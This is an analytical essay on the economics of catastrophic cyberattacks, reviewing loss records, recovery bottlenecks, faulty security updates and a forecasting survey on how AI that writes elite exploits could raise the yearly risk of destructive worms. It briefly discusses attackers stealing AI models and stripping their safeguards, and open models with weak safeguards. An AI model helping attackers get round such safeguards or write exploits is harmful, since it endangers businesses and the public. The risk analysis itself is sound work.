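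Johansmeyer found 21 cyber catastrophes since 1998, with total losses of $310 billion. Natural disasters from 1998 to 2021 cost about $4.3 trillion, or nearly 14 times as much. *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that no cyberattack has ever been catastrophic, but its definition requires casualties and destruction.

The cyber total is uncertain. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) expanded the list to 24 events and drew on 93 estimates from 20 sources. Ten of the events had only one estimate or several identical ones, and Johansmeyer calls his method for choosing between estimates "imperfect, qualitative, and subjective". Even so, better figures probably wouldn't close a 14-fold gap, particularly since many of his estimates for early worms look too high.

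But if losses have a heavy tail, a low total over 25 years is weak evidence that an enormous event can't happen. Halstead and Righetti's worst case is a single event costing about $100 billion, almost a third of Johansmeyer's total. That matches his figure for Hurricane Ian, so a cyber event could cost as much as a major hurricane even if it were mostly reversible.

Restoring a computer also doesn't recover the output lost while it was down. An event that costs the economy $5 billion a day costs $50 billion if the disruption lasts 10 days and $500 billion if it lasts 100. Reversibility limits losses only if recovery is fast, and several things could make recovery slow or impossible.

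An attack can do more damage if it destroys backups. In the Lloyd's scenarios, the version of the worm that deletes backups costs more than the next most severe version, but mainly because it infects more companies. The cost per infected company is almost the same in both versions, at about $315,000 and $317,000. The scenarios therefore seem to include little or no extra cost for losing backups, so the most severe one probably understates the losses. Maersk might have taken far longer to recover from NotPetya without its one surviving server in Ghana.

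The argument that cyberattacks are easier to reverse is weaker when they cause physical damage. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site, and a broken machine can't be restored from a backup. *How Reversibility Differentiates Cyber from Kinetic Warfare* (Johansmeyer, 2023) compares the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline with a missile strike on a Ukrainian wind farm. The pipeline attack was easier to reverse partly because it left the pipeline intact. A cyberattack that destroyed thousands of large transformers would require the same kind of repairs as storm damage. No known attack has come close to this. This record supports Johansmeyer's argument but doesn't rule out such an attack.

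Leaks are irreversible in another way, because nobody can take the data back from the thieves. AI models may add to the problem. Jess Fung of Guy Carpenter told Actuarial Review about a case in which ChatGPT falsely said that a Norwegian man had murdered his children. According to Fung, OpenAI could block the answer but couldn't erase the underlying data. After a leak, US regulators sometimes require security audits for up to 20 years. But leaks usually interrupt business very little, so they are less likely than destructive attacks to cause the largest economic losses.

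### What if everyone needs help at once?

Recovery times from ordinary incidents depend on help being available. Suppose specialist firms can help 2,000 companies at a time, and each job takes three weeks. If an attack hits 1,000 companies, they all recover in three weeks. If it hits 20,000, the last group finishes after 30 weeks and the average recovery takes 16.5 weeks. With 20 times as many victims, the total time companies spend recovering is 110 times as long.

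These numbers are illustrative. A shared cause can also make each repair easier, and if responders can turn one clean-up method into a tool that victims run themselves, the queue may never form. A queue is more likely when each network needs its own investigation, as it might after a worm that used different weaknesses at each company.

AI could help responders handle more cases. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) describes an agent that reads alerts, works out the state of the network and simulates possible responses before choosing one. For a recorded ransomware infection, it planned to disconnect the infected server, check for other machines contacting the same suspicious address, and rebuild the server with a modern operating system. The plan still needed someone on site because the first step was to unplug a network cable.

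### Can defences cause a large event?

Security software needs high privileges to stop an attack, and it has to update quickly to recognise new ones. Those privileges and fast updates also let one mistake disable a huge number of machines, as the CrowdStrike failure showed in 2024. A fix was available within hours, but machines that couldn't start often needed repair by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights and lost more than $500 million. The modelling company Cyence's best estimate of the total loss was $1.7 billion, while Parametrix's estimate was $5.4 billion. In The Loop, Johansmeyer prefers Cyence's figure, partly because insurers told him that total losses were not far above insured ones.

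Faster defence could make failures caused by faulty updates more frequent. If a supplier releases one update a day and one in 10,000 has a disastrous fault, a disaster happens about once every 27 years. If AI helps the supplier release ten a day with the same error rate, a disaster happens about once every three years. But AI could also test updates better, which might lower the error rate.

Staged release limits the damage from a faulty update. The supplier sends it to a small group of machines, checks that they still work, and then sends it to the rest. If an update is meant for ten million machines and the supplier starts with 1% of them, a fault that immediately crashes machines hits only 100,000. A fault that appears only on a certain date, or on a type of machine missing from the first group, can still go undetected and reach the rest.

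Releasing an update in stages means that most machines wait longer for protection. If the supplier watches the first group for four hours, a worm spreading at WannaCry's early pace could infect ten times as many machines in the meantime. A worm as slow as the Toronto worm would infect only about 10% more. A long wait is therefore reasonable for routine updates, but in an emergency the supplier may have to shorten it and accept a greater risk of breaking its customers' machines.

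Automatic isolation has a similar problem. Few people will notice if a system makes 100 mistakes a year across 100 companies, but if it misclassifies a new version of a popular program as an attack, it could disconnect every machine that runs the program on the same day. A 99% precision rate doesn't measure whether mistakes happen together. Microsoft limits the danger by isolating only workstations, ending the isolation after a set time and letting staff end it sooner. Limiting how many machines the software can isolate without approval would also help, but it would slow the response to a real worm.

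Attackers may be able to misuse these systems too. In CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, warns that under certain conditions an attacker could use the new function to disable every user account.

### Which firms recover slowly?

Pain and Romanosky say that recovery depends on spare systems, separated networks, backups and access to incident responders. Cyber insurers often provide these responders through a list of approved specialists with prices agreed in advance. Specialists who are familiar with the insurer can also speed up payment, because they know what evidence it needs. However, involving several outside firms can add legal and practical complications when a company needs to act quickly.

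Small firms are the least likely to have this help. In North America and Europe, 60–70% of companies with revenue above $1 billion buy cyber insurance, compared with 10–20% of those with $10 million to $100 million and 5–10% of smaller ones. The Geneva Association's members sell insurance and would gain if more firms bought it, but other evidence also suggests that small firms are poorly prepared. In a World Economic Forum survey, 35% of small organisations called their cyber resilience inadequate, seven times the share in 2022.

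Even insured firms don't always use the help available. Pain and Romanosky cite a survey in which almost a third of respondents didn't know whether their policy included free risk-management services. Small firms also rarely have their own security teams. IBM's survey found that in-house teams identified and contained breaches about 15% faster than outside providers. In a large event, many of these firms would be looking for a specialist for the first time, while better-prepared companies would already have one to call.

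## How much more damage do experts expect?

Estimates of how AI changes bug-finding, patching or recovery don't by themselves give a yearly loss. Halstead and Righetti made the most detailed public attempt to calculate one, combining their reconstruction of WannaCry and NotPetya with a small survey. They asked how much more damage worms would do if AI could write elite exploits. They counted only economic losses from worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data, and excluded worms that rewrite their own attacks after release, such as the Toronto prototype.

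### The condition and the people who answered

Respondents had to imagine a study at the end of 2025 finding that open-weight AI models with no safeguards enable 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers to find flaws and write elite exploits, given three months of full-time work.

"Moderately skilled" means an individual professional who can spend up to $10,000 on an attack. Respondents thought there were 10,000 to 100,000 such people, so the condition would give 2,500 to 25,000 of them an ability that almost none had in 2025.

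Halstead and Righetti ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. Thirteen superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and eight cybersecurity experts replied in July and August 2025. In a second wave in December and January, 13 superforecasters but only four experts replied, so the "median expert" in that wave is the midpoint between the two middle answers. The experts were people the researchers could easily reach, and some had commented on drafts of the study. Respondents read a 16-page summary without the researchers' own estimates, which avoided anchoring them, but they had no chance to discuss their answers.

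### From capability to expected damage

The risk model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class i, C is the chance that its members can build a destructive worm within a year, and W is the chance that at least one of them would release it if able. The chance of at least one attack in the year is

P = 1 − (1 − C₁W₁)(1 − C₂W₂) … (1 − C₅W₅),

and the expected damage is P × D, where D is the damage from one attack. The model counts only the first major attack, because that attack might inspire copycats or lead to better defences.

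The two parts of C are writing the elite exploit and doing the rest of the work. The table gives median estimates from the authors, experts and superforecasters, in that order, assuming no further AI progress.

| Attackers | Can write an elite exploit | Can do the rest | At least one is willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone hobbyists | 0 / 0 / 0% | 1 / 0 / 1% | 99 / 90 / 99% |
| Lone professionals | 0.1 / 0 / 0.5% | 8 / 0 / 7% | 85 / 85 / 99% |
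| Teams of ten | 6 / 1 / 25% | 33 / 5 / 50% | 4 / 60 / 90% |
| Mid-level cyber states | 33 / 27 / 70% | 100 / 55 / 95% | 4 / 57 / 18% |
| Leading cyber states | 95 / 94 / 95% | 100 / 98 / 99% | 3 / 35 / 5% |

AI that writes exploits would matter mainly because it helps lone hackers, who are willing to cause a systemic cyber event but unable to. States already have the ability, but by the paper's estimates they are unwilling to use it.

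The three sets of estimates start from very different yearly chances of an attack. Multiplying the medians gives about 4% for the authors, 38% for the experts and 26% for the superforecasters. (The study's simulations use full distributions, so their results may differ from these products.) Most of the experts' 38% comes from their estimate of a 35% chance each year that a leading state would be willing to release such a worm. The only known case is Russia's release of NotPetya.

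The effect of AI depends heavily on whether it helps with the other tasks in an attack as well as writing exploits. If Halstead and Righetti's medians are kept except for the lone professionals' exploit-writing figure, which is raised to 25%, the lone professionals' chance of an attack becomes 25% × 8% × 85%, or 1.7%, and the total rises from about 4% to 6%. If AI could do all the other tasks too, the lone professionals' chance would be 21% and the total about 25%. Halstead and Righetti think a model that is good at exploits would probably be good at the other tasks as well.

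The model also treats everyone in a class as equally capable, even though the condition is that a quarter of them gain an ability. If instead 2% of lone professionals (25% × 8%) could do all the work, the chance that at least one of that 2% is willing would be about 4%, not 1.7%. Halstead and Righetti say that, in retrospect, it might have been better to include the number of attackers separately. Their formula for the added risk also assumes that defenders gain nothing from AI, which biases the result upwards.

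Under the condition, the model's estimate of expected damage from the first major worm rises by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The uncertainty is large, with 90% intervals spanning a factor of ten to a hundred.

### The direct forecasts

In the first wave, respondents also forecast the damage without using the model. The baseline chances in the table are calculated from the reported increases of 3.5 times for the median expert and three times for the median superforecaster.

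| Forecast for 2026 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing $10 billion or more, baseline | 12% | 5% |
| The same, if AI meets the condition | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all destructive worms, baseline | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, if AI meets the condition | $67 billion | $33 billion |

Respondents pointed out that lone hackers are numerous and less restrained than states. They also thought less skilled attackers were more likely to cause enormous damage by accident, because their worms would be poorly targeted.

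These forecasts are conditional, so 41% isn't the experts' overall estimate for 2026. Someone who accepted the experts' figures and thought AI had a 50% chance of meeting the condition would put the chance of a $10 billion worm at about 26%.

### More worms or larger ones?

The risk model can't show whether AI makes worms larger, because it uses the same D with and without the new capability. Any increase has to come from P, so the model assumes the frequency hypothesis. Halstead and Righetti do think AI might also raise D, for instance by helping people who want to cause as much destruction as possible.

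They also give three inconsistent ranges for D: $10 billion to $150 billion where they derive it, $1 billion to $150 billion where they apply it to the survey answers, and $10 billion to $100 billion where they convert the direct forecasts into dollars. If the first two ranges each cover the middle 90% of a log-normal distribution, their medians are about $39 billion and $12 billion. That difference is as large as the estimated effect of AI on risk, based on the superforecasters' forecasts.

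The direct forecasts give no sign that respondents expected individual worms to do much more damage. If worms arrive independently, a 12% yearly chance of at least one corresponds to about 0.12 worms a year, and a 41% chance to 0.53, or 4.2 times as many. The median expert's expected damage rises by a factor of 4.5. For the superforecasters, the number of worms rises by a factor of 3.2 and the damage by 3.3. More frequent worms can therefore explain nearly all of the extra damage, and the average worm would be only about 5% more costly. This test is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, and the damage totals include worms that cause less than $10 billion in damage.

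Halstead and Righetti also asked respondents to assign probabilities to bands of total annual damage, from $100 million up to $10 trillion. These bands don't separate frequency from severity either. Two $6 billion worms produce the same total as one $12 billion worm, so more frequent worms would move probability into higher bands even if no single worm became larger.

### Are the dollar figures too high?

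Halstead and Righetti find their respondents' baseline damage estimates implausibly high. WannaCry and NotPetya together cost about $11 billion, which averages out to on the order of $1 billion a year over 2009 to 2025. The survey's baselines are at least ten times that annual average.

Tiny probabilities of extreme losses account for part of the gap. The median expert gave a 0.095% chance that worms would cause between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in 2026, and the median superforecaster gave 0.1%. If we count damage in that range as $3 trillion, these probabilities add about $3 billion to the expected damage, which is a fifth of the experts' baseline and almost a third of the superforecasters'. Yet the reconstruction of past worms suggests that losses in the trillions are implausible. An answer of 0.01% would have expressed almost the same belief but added only $300 million.

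The historical average could also be too low, since a short record of heavy-tailed losses often contains no extreme event. Halstead and Righetti give more weight to a calculation that combines the forecast chance of a $10 billion worm with their own damage range. For the first major worm, this gives a baseline of $2.4 billion a year using the experts' answers and $990 million using the superforecasters'.

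The baseline matters more than the multiplier. Multiplying a baseline of $1 billion by three to five adds $2 billion to $4 billion a year, but the respondents' own totals imply an extra $52 billion for the median expert and $23 billion for the median superforecaster. The multipliers are more credible than the totals, though both come from the same few people.

### Would safeguards or a head start help?

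The main forecasts assume that anyone can download the model. Respondents also considered two other policies.

Under the first, companies keep their models on their own servers, train them to refuse requests for exploits, and aim to block any general way around the safeguards within two weeks. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought these measures would make a $10 billion worm less likely than open release would. Respondents expected the measures to stop mainly lone hackers. Several worried that a more capable group would steal the model, remove its safeguards and sell exploits as a service.

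This policy also assumed that open-weight models in 2026 would be no better than the best ones of August 2024, but GLM-5.3 is better. Safeguards on one company's model do little to stop an attacker who can download another model of similar ability, so the respondents' estimates probably overstate how much such safeguards help now.

The second policy gives defenders a four-month head start. Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three vetted groups of bug hunters get an unrestricted model, while the public gets one with safeguards. After four months, the developer releases the unrestricted model for anyone to download. The median respondent in each group expected this policy to reduce the risk too, but some respondents thought four months was too short or that the later release would cancel much of the benefit.

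Suppose open release triples the yearly rate of large worms, and defenders' head start only delays that increase by four months. The delay alone would reduce the expected number of large worms in the first year by 22%, compared with no head start. Any larger reduction would have to come from defenders fixing flaws in time.

Project Glasswing is the closest real example, and most of the flaws it reported to open-source maintainers still had no known patch after seven months. But the four companies in the survey's policy would repair their own products, which include the operating systems that a very large worm would most likely target.

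Respondents disagreed strongly about the size of both effects, and the survey produced no clear consensus on which policy is best.

### Has AI already met the condition?

Halstead and Righetti report two sets of forecasts for when AI would meet the condition. Their summary gives 2031 for the median expert and 2029 for the median superforecaster, while the main text gives 2032 and 2030. The forecasts were made before Mythos Preview and all four dates now look too late, so the one-year difference hardly matters.

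When Halstead and Righetti finished the study in 2026, they didn't think AI had met the condition, because nobody had released a model as capable as Mythos without strong safeguards. They couldn't rule out that such a model would meet it. GLM-5.3, which has weak safeguards, has since made the question more pressing.

Even so, success on exploit tests doesn't establish that a quarter of lone professionals could write an elite exploit. Establishing that would take a study of such people trying to write one, and nobody seems to have published such a study. The Anthropic engineers who got a working exploit from Mythos Preview overnight were using an unreleased model, and a working exploit isn't necessarily elite.

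The forecasts predate Mythos, which makes their condition more likely to hold but doesn't directly change how much damage would follow if it did. Their baseline assumes no AI progress after 2025, which is no longer possible.

### How other forecasts compare

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025. The experts rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds and could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. They estimated a more than 10% chance that "weapons and cyberattacks" would cause a catastrophe by late 2030, even if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce the risk. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

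This result is not directly comparable with the worm survey's, which sounds less alarming. The category here includes biological and autonomous weapons, so an expert could give a high figure while expecting no large cyberattack. Saeri and colleagues also report averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the worm survey reports medians.

For a rough comparison, suppose worms above $100 billion are a tenth as common as those above $10 billion, which corresponds to a tail index of 1. The worm survey's yearly figures then imply these chances of at least one $100 billion worm in five years:

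| | Baseline | If AI meets the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 6% | 23% |
| Median superforecaster | 2.5% | 8% |

An answer slightly above 10% would fall between the two forecasts that assume the condition. Halstead and Righetti would probably consider all four figures too high, since they think about $150 billion is a rough upper limit on the damage from one worm.

The 272 experts' figures are also open to doubt. Even with mitigation, they gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe by late 2030. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would exceed 70%. The risks overlap, so the implied chance is lower, but people who judge risks one at a time may not notice what their answers add up to. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

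The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a survey conducted in May and June 2026, after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Respondents forecast financial losses from cybercrime, and for many questions they considered specific scenarios for AI progress. Comparing answers between scenarios helps isolate the effect of AI, as the worm survey's condition does. But total cybercrime losses include many small frauds as well as any large attacks, so even an accurate forecast would provide little information about the largest events.

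*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), written by a group of insurers and AI researchers, puts more emphasis on severity. It argues that the worst incidents involving AI agents appear to be getting more serious, from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death lawsuits in 2025. These examples are few and aren't cyberattacks, so they are weak evidence about worms. Trout also works for a company that insures AI.

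Trout and colleagues' argument about indirect losses is more relevant. They warn that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it caused a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover, as they did with terrorism insurance after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The worm study counts losses to victims' customers and suppliers, but its damage range can include little of the loss from a wider economic crisis. If Trout and colleagues are right, the trillion-dollar answers in the survey are more plausible than they look, though no cyberattack has ever caused such a chain of events.

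### How long would a change take to show?

Two destructive worms caused at least $1 billion of damage between 2009 and 2025, a rate of about 0.13 a year. At that rate, we would expect 0.6 such worms in the next five years, or 1.9 if AI tripled the rate. The table shows how many worms it would take to reject the old rate at the usual 5% significance level, and how likely we would be to see that many if the rate had tripled.

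| Years | Expected at old rate | Expected at triple rate | Worms needed | Chance of seeing them if the rate has tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 3 | 29% |
| 10 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 4 | 52% |
| 20 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 6 | 76% |

After ten years, we would have only about an even chance of detecting a tripling. In practice, detection would take longer because the old rate is uncertain. With two events, the old rate's 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.015 to 0.45 a year, which includes the tripled rate. The two worms also appeared within seven weeks of each other and used the same leaked exploit, so they may be closer to one event than two.

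We can learn something sooner if we accept less certainty. If we start out thinking that the old rate and the tripled rate are equally likely, five years without a large worm would lower the probability that the rate has tripled to 22%, while five years with two would raise it to 72%.

A change in the size of worms would take far longer to detect. If the tail index fell from 1.5 to 1.2, as in the earlier example, we would need data on roughly 120 large worms to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Even at the tripled rate, collecting that data would take more than 300 years.

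Events that precede a worm are more common and could provide earlier evidence. Halstead and Righetti reviewed 287 zero-days that Google had recorded in real attacks since 2020 and found about four elite exploits from 2020 to 2024, then five in 2025. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, the chance of five or more of the nine falling in 2025 would be about 1%. However, they used an AI model to identify the elite exploits, and no one outside the study has checked the result. Investigators may also have become better at catching such exploits.

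They attribute none of the nine to lone hobbyists or ordinary lone professionals. Most of the known developers were states or companies that sell spyware to governments. Such developers usually want to keep an exploit secret and have little reason to put it in a worm. The only individual they name as a developer is Orange Tsai, a security researcher who has won many hacking competitions. An elite exploit in the hands of a moderately skilled lone hacker would be much stronger evidence that the survey's condition was coming true, and it could appear years before any change in the number of large worms.
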